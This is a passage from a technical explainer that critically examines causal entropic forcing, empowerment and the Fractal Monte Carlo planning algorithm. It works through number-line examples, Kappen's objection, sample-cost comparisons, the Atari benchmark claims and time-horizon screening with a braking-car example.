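- **A cart and pole.** The force acted on the cart alone. The cart swung the hanging pole up and kept it upright. The proposed explanation is that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle. A pole that whirls round and round also passes through every angle, but always in the same direction, which limits the range of its angular momentum.
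- **A tool puzzle.** A large disc, which stood for an animal, could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. It knocked a second small disc into the tube, and the collision freed the first, which the large disc could then push around.
- **A cooperation puzzle.** Two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on one end of a string. The string pulled an object within reach only if both discs pushed their handles down together. The discs started out of line with each other, moved into line, pushed in tandem and then pushed the object about.

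The article gives no value of τ for any of the four simulations and leaves the numerical settings to a supplement. It does report that, for the behaviours to appear, the energy k_B T_c had to exceed the system's typical energy, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and τ had to exceed the system's typical time scale. For the cart and pole, that time scale is how long the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. A weight on a light rod one metre long, released from the horizontal, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the horizontal on the other side, so an agent with such a pole would have to simulate at least that far ahead.

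Independent confirmation is scarce. One programmer tried to reimplement Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle-in-a-box experiment, but reports in the project's notes that the code cannot reproduce it reliably. The programmer attributes this to an error in the code, so the failure is weak evidence against the original result.

### A deadly edge on the number line

The example of the piece on the number line shows how an obstacle produces a force. Suppose the piece is lost if it steps below 0. For τ = 3 ticks, the table gives the number of paths on which the piece survives.

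| Starting position | Surviving paths, left first | Surviving paths, right first | Total | Entropy if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.585 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.585 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.807 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 4 or more | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 bits |

An agent that counts surviving paths steps right from 0, 1 or 2. The entropy rises most steeply at the edge, so the force is strongest there. It rises by 1 bit between 0 and 1, by 0.222 bits between 1 and 2, and by 0.193 bits between 2 and 3, and is flat from 3 onwards. A piece at 3 is four steps from −1 and can't get there in three ticks, so the edge doesn't affect its score. In general, the edge lowers the scores only of positions up to τ − 1, so an agent can't detect a dead end that lies one tick beyond τ.

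The random kicks to the particle in the box have no maximum size, so the influence of the walls would fade with distance instead of stopping at a definite point.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be zero in the systems that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated. He treats time as discrete steps. The next state depends only on the present state and the noise, so the entropy of a path is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of each later step. With Gaussian noise, the entropy of a step depends only on how widely the noise scatters the next state. Gravity and other regular forces move the centre of the scatter without widening it. If the noise is the same in every state, path entropy therefore does not change with the starting state, and there is no gradient to produce a force.

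When a fair coin decides each move of a piece on an open number line, each tick adds 1 bit of path entropy, so three ticks give 3 bits from any start. If a wind also carries the piece two extra places to the right whenever it is beyond position 10, each position still has two equally likely successors, so the path entropy remains 3 bits.

The formula Wissner-Gross and Freer use for their simulations leads to the same conclusion. The probability of a path depends on the sizes of its kicks, and a kick to the left is as likely as an equal kick to the right. So every path that starts with a kick to the right has an equally probable counterpart that starts with the opposite kick and continues with the same later ones. The two paths' contributions to the average cancel unless something removes one of them.

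This undermines the explanation of the pole's behaviour. Each sequence of kicks produces exactly one path, whether the pole is upright or hanging, and the path entropy measures the variety of those sequences, which is the same in both cases. The entropy therefore doesn't reflect that small kicks cause large differences in angle when the pole is upright, whereas a hanging pole soon returns to the bottom.

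Walls don't restore the force if the system bounces off them without losing energy, which Kappen notes is the case in all four simulations. He treats a bouncing path as the mirror image of a path that continues through the wall. On the number line, suppose a wall stands midway between −1 and 0, so a piece that would land on −1 bounces back to 0. From 0, the piece then moves to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every position has two successors, so there are eight paths and 3 bits of entropy from every start. With a deadly edge instead of a wall, only three paths from 0 survive.

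The mirror argument holds only if different moves lead to different states. If the piece could also move two places, a double step left from 0 would bounce back to 1, where a single step right also leads, and the entropy would be lower near the wall. Including velocity in the state keeps the two results distinct, because the piece that bounced arrives at a different speed. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths include momentum, so Kappen's argument applies to them.

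Kappen identifies several changes that could bring back a force:

- The noise could vary from state to state.
- The walls could absorb the system instead of reflecting it, as the deadly edge does.
- Some variables could be hidden from the path description, so that the next visible state no longer depends only on the present one.
- In continuous time, where the path entropy is infinite, *relative entropy* could replace it. This compares the system's paths with those of a second, reference system. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

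Absorbing walls are a plausible explanation for the behaviour of the particle in the box, because the derivation in the 2013 article assigns zero probability to paths that leave the permitted region, which is closer to absorption than to an elastic bounce. In that case, as Kappen points out, the behaviour comes entirely from the walls. The pole's swing-up is harder to explain this way, since a wall at the end of the rail limits the cart and not the angle of the pole. Kappen thinks hidden variables might account for the tool and cooperation puzzles but not for the two simpler systems. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply. Until someone shows which of these conditions their simulations met, the simulations are poor evidence that path entropy caused the behaviour.

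A separate comment concerns priority. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, lists that paper's main equations beside algebraically similar ones from his 2004 model of an elastic body. However, the 2004 equations describe the probabilities of states and don't include paths or a time horizon.

### Trees of choices and groups of agents

Kappen's cancellation does not arise if some states have more successors than others, which is common in models with a finite list of states. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses path entropy in a toy model of a poverty trap to describe how many pathways remain open from a given state. It calls the 2013 claim about intelligent agents controversial and avoids claiming that people or systems seek high path entropy.

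Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use the idea to predict how groups decide. In their account, an observer with no reason to favour any path should consider every available future path equally likely. The probability of a first move is then proportional to the number of paths that begin with it. From position 1, beside the deadly edge, the piece would step right with probability 4/6.

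In their simplest example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. If door A has the four options, equal weight on all five paths sends each agent through A with probability 4/5; if door B has them, the probability is 1/5. Mann and Garnett average the two cases. All eight agents then choose the same door about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent if each tosses a coin. In their general model, each option leads to an unknown number of further options. If no branch of the tree can die out, an agent that has seen A others choose the first door and B choose the second follows the first group with probability

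(A + 1)/(A + B + 2)

This matches Weber's law, according to which people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences. It is also Laplace's rule of succession, the standard estimate of the chance that an unfamiliar coin lands heads after A heads and B tails. The agents appear to attract one another because the observer doesn't know which door is better and learns something from each choice.

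However, Mann and Garnett also claim that sticking together maximises the group's expected path entropy, which is false in the two-door example. An agent behind the better door has four equally likely options, which add 2 bits, and an agent behind the other door adds none. Since the better door is equally likely to be A or B, each agent adds 1 bit on average, and the eight agents add 8 bits whatever rule they follow. The choice of doors adds about 6.7 bits under the cohesive rule, for a total of about 14.7. It adds 8 bits if the agents toss independent coins, for a total of 16, which is the maximum.

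Agents can gather without looking ahead at all. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents wander at random on a square grid and stop while they touch at least two others. They form chains that stretch across the grid once they fill about 46 per cent of it, compared with about 59 per cent for agents placed at random and left there.

### Empowerment

Players of the board game Othello tend to do better if they keep more legal moves available, which is called mobility. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), start from this idea but argue that counting actions is too crude, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They ask instead how much influence an agent's actions have on what it later senses.

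*n-step empowerment* is the greatest amount of information that a sequence of n actions can carry about the agent's sensor reading at the end of the sequence:

E = max I(a₁, …, aₙ; s_{t+n})

Here I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits of information that the final reading gives about the actions. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line. The agent's actions are the message and its sensor is the receiver.

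In a deterministic model, the actions determine the final reading, so if the sensor shows the whole state, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of states in the final slice. On the open number line, the final slice after three ticks has four states, so the empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The table compares empowerment with two other measures and shows what happens if a coin toss determines each move instead of the agent.

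| Measure | Agent chooses the moves | Coin decides the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Path entropy, all paths equally likely | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Entropy of the final slice, random moves | 1.811 bits | 1.811 bits |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Path entropy is the largest of the three because it counts the three routes to −1 separately. Random moves give less than 2 bits because they end at −1 and 1 more often than at the other two positions, while the empowerment calculation lets the agent favour straight routes until all four positions are equally likely. If a coin toss determines each move, the first two measures stay the same but empowerment falls to zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, with empowerment measuring the variety that the agent can produce deliberately and leaving out the spread that comes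 from chance.

Empowerment, unlike path entropy, also differs between an upright and a hanging pole. Tiomkin and colleagues show that, when actions are small and the noise is Gaussian, empowerment depends on how strongly earlier actions affect later states. A small push has a large effect on a pole near the upright position, so empowerment is high there. Their controller chooses the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next step, and it balances an inverted pendulum without any external reward. Their general formula also covers a variant of causal entropic forcing in which the agent's action kicks the system at the start of the path. Because this variant measures the effect of the agent's own kick, its value can differ between states even when the background noise does not.

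Near a deadly edge, the score depends on whether death counts as an outcome. A piece at 1 can end three ticks later at 0, 2 or 4, or dead at −1. If the sensor registers death, the ability to die counts as influence like any other, so these are four distinct outcomes and the piece has the same 2 bits of empowerment as a piece far from the edge. The score falls only at 0, to log₂ 3 bits. If the designer leaves dead outcomes out of the count, the scores at positions 0 to 3 become 1, 1.585, 1.585 and 2 bits, and the agent has a reason to move away from the edge.

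### Fractal AI's "common sense" mode

Fractal AI can also run without a reward. Each walker's score, the *virtual reward*, is R^α × D^β, where R is the reward at the walker's state and D is its distance from another walker picked at random. Walkers with low scores tend to copy those with higher ones. If α is zero, the score depends only on distance, and the walkers spread as far apart as they can. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester call this setting "common sense" and describe it as a clever autopilot that can keep a plane flying almost indefinitely, but they report no measurements of such flights.

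They also call it nearly equivalent to maximising empowerment, citing a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), *Empowerment*, which describes empowerment as a measure of how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. Distance between walkers measures neither reliability nor perceptibility. If gusts of wind scatter the simulated planes, the walkers spread out even though the pilot has no control over where they go. The result also depends on how the programmer defines distance. In a separate rocket experiment, Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester measured distance using only position and velocity, and found that adding the other coordinates made performance worse.

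Setting α to zero also removes the zero reward that marks a dead state, because any reward raised to the power zero is 1 (by convention, this includes zero itself). A dead walker at −1 might then score well because it is far from a living one at 3. As with reshaped rewards, the programmer has to multiply the score by R₀ afterwards.

Even a correct count of futures doesn't measure whether any of them are good. The entropy-based "intelligent decision" has the same weakness. A particle that stays in the centre of its box will stay there even if the only thing worth having is in a corner. Counting futures can produce some useful behaviour without a reward, because almost everything an agent could do depends on certain conditions. If the state includes a robot's battery charge and the battery could run flat within τ, the robot has more futures if it recharges. But it has no reason to deliver a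 parcel if keeping it leaves more possibilities open.

Klyubin and colleagues give an example from evolution. If creatures live in complete darkness and eyes take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment would remove the eyes. If the creatures can make a flash of light that they can see, the same selection would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful to them.

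The title of their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, suggests using such scores only to choose between actions that are otherwise equally good. A person could also supply the goal. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester suggest a drone whose only goal of its own is not to crash. When its operator pushes the control stick forward, the simulated paths become more likely to begin with forward flight, and the drone follows the command unless that would lead to a collision.

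## Sampling the cone: the Fractal Monte Carlo algorithm and the cost of depth

Most of the scores described so far are sums, averages or counts over a cone, and for most systems the whole cone is too large to compute. In a video game with six actions, each tick multiplies the number of paths by six, so after 15 ticks there are 6¹⁵, or about 4.7 × 10¹¹. Even a program that simulates each shared beginning of these paths only once has to simulate about 5.6 × 10¹¹ ticks. At a million ticks per second, it would take six and a half days to choose one action.

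The total is much smaller if many paths meet at the same states. On the open number line, 15 ticks give 32,768 paths, but the 15 slices after the start contain only 135 states in total. A program that never repeats a simulation from the same position at the same time needs only 240 simulated moves. Paths in a video game are much less likely to reach the same state, because the state includes every enemy, timer and score, so the program has to work with a sample of the cone.

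### Sparse sampling

When the model involves chance, one action can lead to many different next states, which makes the cone even larger. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) showed that a planner can ignore most of these states. (A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action.) The algorithm, called sparse sampling, builds a tree of simulated futures. From the present state, it calls the simulator C times for each of the k actions. It does the same from every sampled state, down to a depth of H ticks. Then it works backwards from the end of the tree. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action.

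The running time is proportional to (kC)^H. With two actions and three samples of each, a tree three ticks deep has 6³ = 216 end points, and one ten ticks deep has about 60 million. The running time does not depend on the number of states in the world, even if that number is infinite. The planner needs only the average value of each action, which a few samples can estimate well even though they give a poor picture of where the action can lead.

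The method comes with a guarantee, but meeting it takes a great deal of computation. Kearns and colleagues discount future rewards, multiplying a reward's weight by a number γ below 1 for each tick of delay. Suppose there are two actions, no reward is greater than 1, and γ is 0.9, so the discounted total cannot exceed 10. Their formulas then require a depth of 79 ticks and about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ samples per action, or roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ simulator calls, to guarantee a result within 1 of the best possible. Sampling less at deeper levels can reduce the running time to its square root, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

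They also show that no planner can avoid exponential growth in general. One example is a tree in which each state offers two actions, no two paths meet, and a single reward lies at a randomly chosen end point H ticks away. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so a planner that can only call the simulator needs a number of calls proportional to 2^H to find it. Any method that needs fewer calls on deep problems must therefore rely on something this tree lacks, such as rewards along the way that help locate the final one.

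Sparse sampling saves no computation in a deterministic game. Each action has only one next state, so one sample per action is enough and the tree becomes the full look-ahead tree, with k^H end points. For six actions and 15 ticks, that is again 4.7 × 10¹¹ end points.

### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows a tree one path at a time and uses most of its simulations on the actions that have done well so far. In each round, the program follows the existing tree down to its edge, adds a new state there, plays on from that state (often with random moves), and uses the result to update the average for every action on the path.

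UCT, the best-known version, chooses among actions inside the tree by adding a bonus to each action's average:

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the program has tried this action there, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited the state 100 times. Action A has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries, and action B has averaged 0.5 over 20. A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.98, so the program tries B next. B's bonus shrinks as the program tries it more, and if B keeps doing worse, the program returns to A.

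*Fractal AI Book #1* claims that the resources MCTS needs grow exponentially with depth, while those of its own algorithm grow linearly. This compares two different quantities. A thousand MCTS simulations of 15 ticks take at most 15,000 simulated ticks, and a thousand of 30 ticks take at most 30,000, so the resources needed for a fixed number of simulations also grow linearly with depth. The number of simulations needed to *guarantee* a good choice can grow exponentially, but the tree with one hidden reward shows that this is true of every planner that only has a simulator.

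### Fractal Monte Carlo, step by step

*Fractal Monte Carlo* (FMC) is the algorithm that Hernández Cerezo and his collaborators built from their theory. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Place every walker at the agent's present state.
2. Give each walker a random first action, simulate one tick, and store that first action as a label.
3. For each walker, read the reward at its state and measure its distance from one other walker, picked at random.
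4. Multiply the reward by the distance to get the walker's virtual reward.
5. Compare each walker's virtual reward with that of a second random walker. If its own is lower, it may *clone*, which means that it replaces its state and its label with the other walker's.
6. Move the walkers on with new random actions and repeat from step 3 until they reach the time horizon τ.
7. Choose the agent's next action according to the labels that the walkers now carry.

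The distance in step 3 gives an estimate of crowding with little computation. Comparing every pair of 300 walkers would take 44,850 measurements per tick, while comparing each walker with one random partner takes 300. Walkers in a crowded region tend to draw nearby partners and get low scores, so the swarm spreads out as well as moving towards reward. The aim is for the density of walkers to match the reward density on each slice.

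When a walker with virtual reward V is compared with one that has a higher virtual reward W, it clones with probability (W − V)/V, capped at 1. A walker with zero virtual reward always clones.

The table shows one round on the number line, where position 3 has a reward of 5 and every other position has a reward of 1. The four walkers are three ticks into a longer scan, and the numbers are unscaled.

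| Walker | First step | Position | Reward | Distance (partner) | Virtual reward | Compared with | Chance of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | −1 | 1 | 2 (B) | 2 | D | 1 |
| B | Left | −3 | 1 | 6 (D) | 6 | C | 0 |
| C | Right | 1 | 1 | 4 (B) | 4 | B | ½ |
| D | Right | 3 | 5 | 2 (C) | 10 | A | 0 |

Walker A copies D, so it moves to position 3 and its label changes from "left" to "right". If C stays put, three of the four labels are now "right". But half the time C copies B, and the labels are evenly split. This move doesn't increase C's reward, since positions −3 and 1 have the same reward. B scored higher only because its random partner happened to be far away.

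This randomness affects the final count. Suppose 30 walkers start with 15 labels for each of two equally good actions, and in every round each walker has a 30 per cent chance of copying another at random. After 15 rounds, an action's share of the labels has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so a split of 70 to 30 could easily arise by chance. With 300 walkers the standard deviation falls to about 8 points. An action can also lose all of its labels, and it cannot regain any during the same scan, whatever the walkers find later.

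Cloning is an old idea that statisticians use in particle filters, which track a moving object by discarding simulated positions that fit the data badly and duplicating those that fit well. FMC's contribution is to combine reward with distance from a random partner, and to base the decision on the first actions that survive.

### Where the descriptions disagree

The published descriptions of FMC differ in ways that change its behaviour. The first difference is which walker clones. In the text of the theory, the poorer walker copies the richer one, as above, but one of the two versions of the pseudo-code in circulation reverses the comparison. Taken literally, that version gives the poorer walker no chance of cloning and the richer one a negative chance, so only walkers with a virtual reward of zero ever clone. The version in *Fractal AI Book #1* has the comparison in the right order. A tutorial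 for Fragile, the project's later software library, prints cloning "probabilities" that range from −0.934 to 10.511. These values fit the corrected rule, because (W − V)/V is negative when a walker compares itself with a poorer one, and the program can treat a negative value as no chance of cloning.

The book's pseudo-code also rescales the rewards but doesn't use the results. Contrary to the text, it computes virtual reward from the original rewards. This partly helps, because a dead walker keeps its reward of zero and is certain to clone, but the walker it copies may also be dead.

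The two versions also differ in how far they look ahead. In the one that Hernández Cerezo and colleagues describe, every walker moves each round, and then some clone. In the book's pseudo-code, a walker either clones or moves in each round. If 30 per cent of walkers clone per round, a scan with a nominal depth of 15 ticks ends with the average walker only about 11.5 ticks ahead, and the walkers are spread over several slices. Hernández Cerezo's blog post *Fractal AI "recipe"* (2018) avoids this by having each walker continue until its own simulated time reaches τ.

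The rule for choosing an action also varies. The blog post and the book average the walkers' first actions. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues first describe choosing the action with the most walkers, but their detailed instructions for games are to take the average and pick the action nearest to it. The two rules can give very different results. If a program numbers "left", "stay" and "right" as 1, 2 and 3, and half the walkers start with "left" and half with "right", the average is 2, so the agent stays where it is although no walker chose that. Averaging steering angles can likewise send the agent into a tree straight ahead when the walkers have found a way round it on either side. The slides of a 2018 EuroPython talk, *hacking reinforcement learning*, give the more sensible rule for a list of actions, which is to take the one that most walkers share. Fragile includes methods for following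 either the majority or the single best walker.

These rules all differ from the theory's entropy-based "intelligent decision", which chose a step left in the earlier example with a reward of 5 at position 3. A scan that distributed walkers in proportion to reward would put five-eighths of them at position 3, and all of those would have started with a step right. Counting walkers therefore favors the step right, which is the better choice. FMC's results can't support the theory's entropy formula, because FMC doesn't use it.

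### What cloning buys

Cloning helps most when mistakes show up quickly. Suppose that an agent has two actions at each of ten ticks, and that one of them is immediately fatal each time. A random path survives with probability 1/1,024. If 300 walkers move independently, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1,023/1,024)³⁰⁰ ≈ 25 per cent

With cloning, about half the walkers die at the first tick and copy survivors before the second. The swarm fails only if all 300 walkers choose the fatal action at the same tick, which has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. Even under the looser rule that lets a dead walker copy another dead one, about 40 walkers are alive after the tenth move if all walkers move before any copy. Cloning doesn't change the number of simulated ticks, which is 3,000.

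The blog post states that FMC needs about 1,000 times fewer paths than ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, but the factor depends on the problem. In this example, a 95 per cent chance of at least one survivor after ten ticks requires about 3,070 walkers with independent sampling and eight with cloning, if the dead copy only the living. That is a factor of about 380. With 20 ticks, the numbers are about 3.1 million and nine, a factor of nearly 350,000.

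Now suppose the same choices are fatal, but the deaths show only at the tenth tick. Until then, a walker that made a mistake at tick 2 looks the same and has the same reward as one that didn't, so the swarm can't distinguish which walkers to copy. Each walker still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having made ten correct choices. The chance that the swarm contains a survivor is no better than the 25 per cent for independent walkers, and cloning can lower it, because cloned walkers share the mistakes in their common history.

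If the reward fell as danger approached, cloning could move walkers away from the danger. But early rewards can also mislead the swarm. If the path to a large reward first crosses a region with low rewards, walkers there will tend to copy others that are collecting small rewards elsewhere. The swarm may then abandon the path before any walker reaches the large reward, even though it is well within τ.

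### Linear cost is not full coverage

The computation an FMC scan needs is proportional to the number of walkers times the number of ticks. Its memory use doesn't grow with depth, because it keeps only each walker's current state and first action. The following figures are for 30 walkers in a game with six actions. The last column shows the largest share of the paths that the scan could include, assuming every walker ends with a different path.

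| Time horizon | Paths in the cone | Simulated ticks | Largest share of paths sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ticks | 7,776 | 150 | 0.4 per cent |
| 10 ticks | 6.0 × 10⁷ | 300 | 1 in 2 million |
| 15 ticks | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 450 | 1 in 16 billion |
| 30 ticks | 2.2 × 10²³ | 900 | 1 in 7 × 10²¹ |

With 30 walkers, doubling the horizon from 15 to 30 ticks doubles the computation but squares the number of paths, so the walkers represent a far smaller share of the cone. To keep that share constant, the number of walkers, and so the computation, would have to grow exponentially with the horizon.

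Sampling a tiny share of the paths can still be enough, because thousands of them may differ only in a few moves that don't affect the outcome, and a planner needs only one of them. In a game where enemies move slowly and points are common, a few dozen walkers can find a safe and rewarding direction. But in a game with the same stated time horizon where the only good future requires 15 particular moves in a row, with no reward until the last, 30 random walkers have about a 1 in 16 billion chance of finding it.

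### The Atari results

The main evidence for FMC comes from Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues' tests on 55 Atari 2600 games. FMC beat the average human player, meaning someone with two hours of practice, in 51 games, and the best earlier algorithms in 49. In 25 games, it either exceeded the human record or "solved" the game, meaning that it reached a score limit or could play forever. Eleven of these results came from games whose score counter goes no higher than about a million.

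*Fractal AI Book #1* reports results for a slightly different set of 50 games. In its table, FMC scores higher than the best earlier planning algorithm in 45 games, ties in four (Boxing, Double Dunk, Pong and Tennis), and scores lower in Wizard of Wor, with 99,900 against 161,640. The book attributes that lower score to a limit in the game's score counter, but the table still doesn't support its claim of a win in all 50 games.

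Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues compared Fractal Monte Carlo with UCT on eight games, using UCT results from earlier research. They compared both the scores and the number of samples, or simulator calls, per decision.

| Game | UCT score | FMC score | UCT samples | FMC samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 288,666 | 3,000,000 | 946 |
| Breakout | 406 | 864 | 3,000,000 | 866 |
| Enduro | 788 | 5,279 | 4,000,000 | 390 |
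| Pong | 21 | 21 | 150,000 | 158 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 999,999 | 3,000,000 | 3,691 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 999,999 | 3,000,000 | 964 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 17,970 | 3,000,000 | 1,830 |

(The eighth game is Asterix, for which they give no UCT sample count. FMC scored 999,500 there and UCT 226,000.)

The two algorithms did not run side by side with the same settings, so higher scores from roughly a thousandth of the samples are less impressive than they would be in a controlled test. The paper does not report how far ahead UCT looked, and 3,000,000 samples could mean 10,000 simulations of 300 ticks or 200,000 of 15. A fair test would give both programs the same horizon, number of samples and limit on game length. The limit matters because a program that rarely dies can keep collecting points for as long as the experimenter allows. The book's runs of Asteroids and Atlantis stopped only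 after the score had passed 10 million.

Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues also chose different FMC settings for different games, "by experimentation and intuition". A smaller experiment shows how much the scores may depend on these choices. To compare two kinds of input, they ran eight games with the same settings: 30 walkers, a time horizon of 15 and at most 300 samples per decision. The table compares some of the scores from the runs that used the game's memory as input with the main results in the book.

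| Game | Same settings for every game | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 139,500 | 10,000,100 |
| Bank Heist | 280 | 3,139 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 |
| Ice Hockey | 33 | 64 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 29,410 | 999,990 |
| Q*bert | 22,500 | 999,975 |

Some of these gaps may come from longer games or a different version of the algorithm, but a user shouldn't expect the main results from one standard configuration. The standard settings are also hard to interpret. If the horizon is a number of steps, as the blog post defines it, 30 walkers need 450 samples to look 15 steps ahead, but the limit is 300. Either the program ran fewer walkers, or it stopped before reaching its horizon, or the horizon of 15 was measured in something else, such as video frames.

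In the same experiment, scores were on average 61 per cent higher when the program measured distance between copies of the game's memory instead of screen images. Without Video Pinball, the average advantage falls to 32 per cent. According to the book, memory works better because a trivial change in it can set off fireworks on the screen, which makes two similar states look far apart.

FMC did poorly in some games where points are rare. In Private Eye it scored 41,760, below the practised human's 69,571. This was its only loss to that player in the 50 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross rooms full of traps to collect keys, it scored 5,600. That is slightly better than the practised human's 4,753 and much better than the 500 of earlier planners, but the human record is 1,219,200. If no path within the horizon earns any points, the rewards are all equal and only distance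 guides the walkers.

The main results also mix two algorithms. The standard version builds a new cone for each decision. The other, which the book calls "swarm wave", builds one cone from the start of the game and extends it, with no time horizon, until some path reaches a target score. The program then plays back the best path. This is a search for one good recording of a game, and it works because the emulator is deterministic. The table of scores doesn't show which version produced each result, so the scores are poor evidence about planning with a finite horizon.

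None of these experiments varies τ alone, so they don't show how the score changes as τ grows. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues advise choosing a horizon long enough to reveal which actions lead inevitably to death. They report a single score per game, without the number of runs or the spread of the results. The walkers also had a perfect simulator.

### The rocket and the hook

The book's other test has continuous actions. A simulated rocket flies in a closed two-dimensional space, with one engine for thrust and another for rotation, and a hook hangs from it on a rubber band. The program has to catch a falling rock with the hook, carry it to a marked zone, release it, wait for it to leave, and start again. The hook moves chaotically, so a small change in thrust can soon make a large difference to the hook's position.

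The reward is the rocket's health multiplied by a score for the hook's progress towards its target, which is the nearest rock or, once the hook holds one, the zone. Reaching the target scores 100, and reducing the distance by 20 per cent scores 0.2. Any path that ends farther from the target than the rocket's present state scores about a billionth. This reward gives the walkers frequent guidance, which is when cloning is most useful. It also penalises detours, since a walker that has to swing the hook away from the rock before catching it scores almost nothing while the hook is moving away.

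According to *Fractal AI Book #1*, the program completed the task several times in a row and recovered rocks that it had dropped on the ground. The evidence is a video, with no success rate and no comparison with another algorithm. The stated sample count and horizon are also inconsistent. The book gives 300 walkers with 200 samples each, or 60,000 samples per decision, and describes this as looking two seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 second. But that would take only 20 steps, or 6,000 samples. With 200 steps, either the horizon was 20 seconds or each step lasted 0.01 second. Looking 20 seconds ahead in a chaotic system is much harder than looking two seconds ahead, so the experiment is little help in deciding how long a horizon such a task needs.

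### Since 2018

These scores are now of historical interest. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) combined tree search with a model learned from play and set a new record for overall performance on 57 Atari games. It used only 50 simulations per decision in those games because it had already learned in training which actions were promising and how good a position was likely to be. FMC needs no training, but it starts every decision without that knowledge. Go-Explore, released by Uber AI Labs the same year, is more similar to FMC because it also saves emulator states and returns to them. It keeps an archive of the different places it has reached and explores onward from them, so it doesn't need a reward every few ticks. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without human knowledge of the game, compared with FMC's 5,600.

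The standard test has changed as well. Farama, which maintains the Atari environments, recommends versions in which the game ignores the player's new action and repeats the previous one with probability 0.25. A sequence of 15 actions has about a 1.3 per cent chance of running without any such repeat. A recording found by a swarm-wave search would therefore usually fail on replay, unless the program could also reproduce the game's random choices. Standard FMC is better suited to this test because it can start again from whatever state the game has reached.

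The project has moved towards the version without a horizon. In Fragile's introductory tutorial, 64 walkers start at the beginning of Ms. Pac-Man and run for up to 500 iterations, with no separate scan for each decision. By iteration 451, the best path has a score of 6,530, seven walkers are dead, and 20 have just cloned. Fragile's front page still lists a solver for Montezuma's Revenge and a benchmarking module as future work. The most recent code, from FragileTech, applies the algorithm, under the name "Fractal Gas", to Atari games and simulated robots. It also includes physics simulations and a neural network for learning representations of images, but its description reports no game scores.

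## How far an agent must look to avoid irreversible losses

Some actions are bad enough that an agent should discard them before comparing scores. Under *screening*, the agent rules out an action when every path in the action's conditional cone reaches a dead state by τ. On the number line with a deadly edge below 0, screening forbids a step left from 0 but allows one from 1, because some of the paths that follow reach no dead state by τ.

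If the agent examines the whole cone and its model is right, it never wrongly rejects an action, because it rejects one only when every path is dead by τ, and a longer horizon can't revive any of them. But an action that passes may still lead to certain death after τ. A state is *doomed* if the agent is alive in it but every path from it eventually reaches a dead state. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester advise scanning far enough to detect problems while the agent can still avoid them, which requires detecting every doomed state. That is the right aim, but it doesn't determine how large τ has to be.

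### The braking car

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a wall and cannot steer. Its brakes can reduce its speed by up to 5 m/s every second. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the car needs at least v/a = 4 seconds and v²/2a = 40 metres to stop. If it is less than 40 metres from the wall, it cannot avoid a crash.

With τ = 2 seconds, the simulation covers only the first 20 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 30 metres of full braking. If the wall is 35 metres away, the cone still contains a path on which the car has hit nothing when the simulation ends, but the car is then 5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. When the wall is between 30 and 40 metres away, the car can't avoid hitting it, yet the cone still contains paths without a collision. The width of this blind zone is (v − aτ)²/2a, the distance the car needs to stop from its speed after braking for time τ.

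| Time horizon | Distance covered under full braking | Speed left | Blind zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 4 s | 40 m | 0 | none |

An agent that keeps its speed until screening rules that out will drive into the blind zone. If τ = 2 seconds and the agent decides every tenth of a second, it starts to brake 29 to 31 metres from the wall and hits the wall at about 10 m/s.

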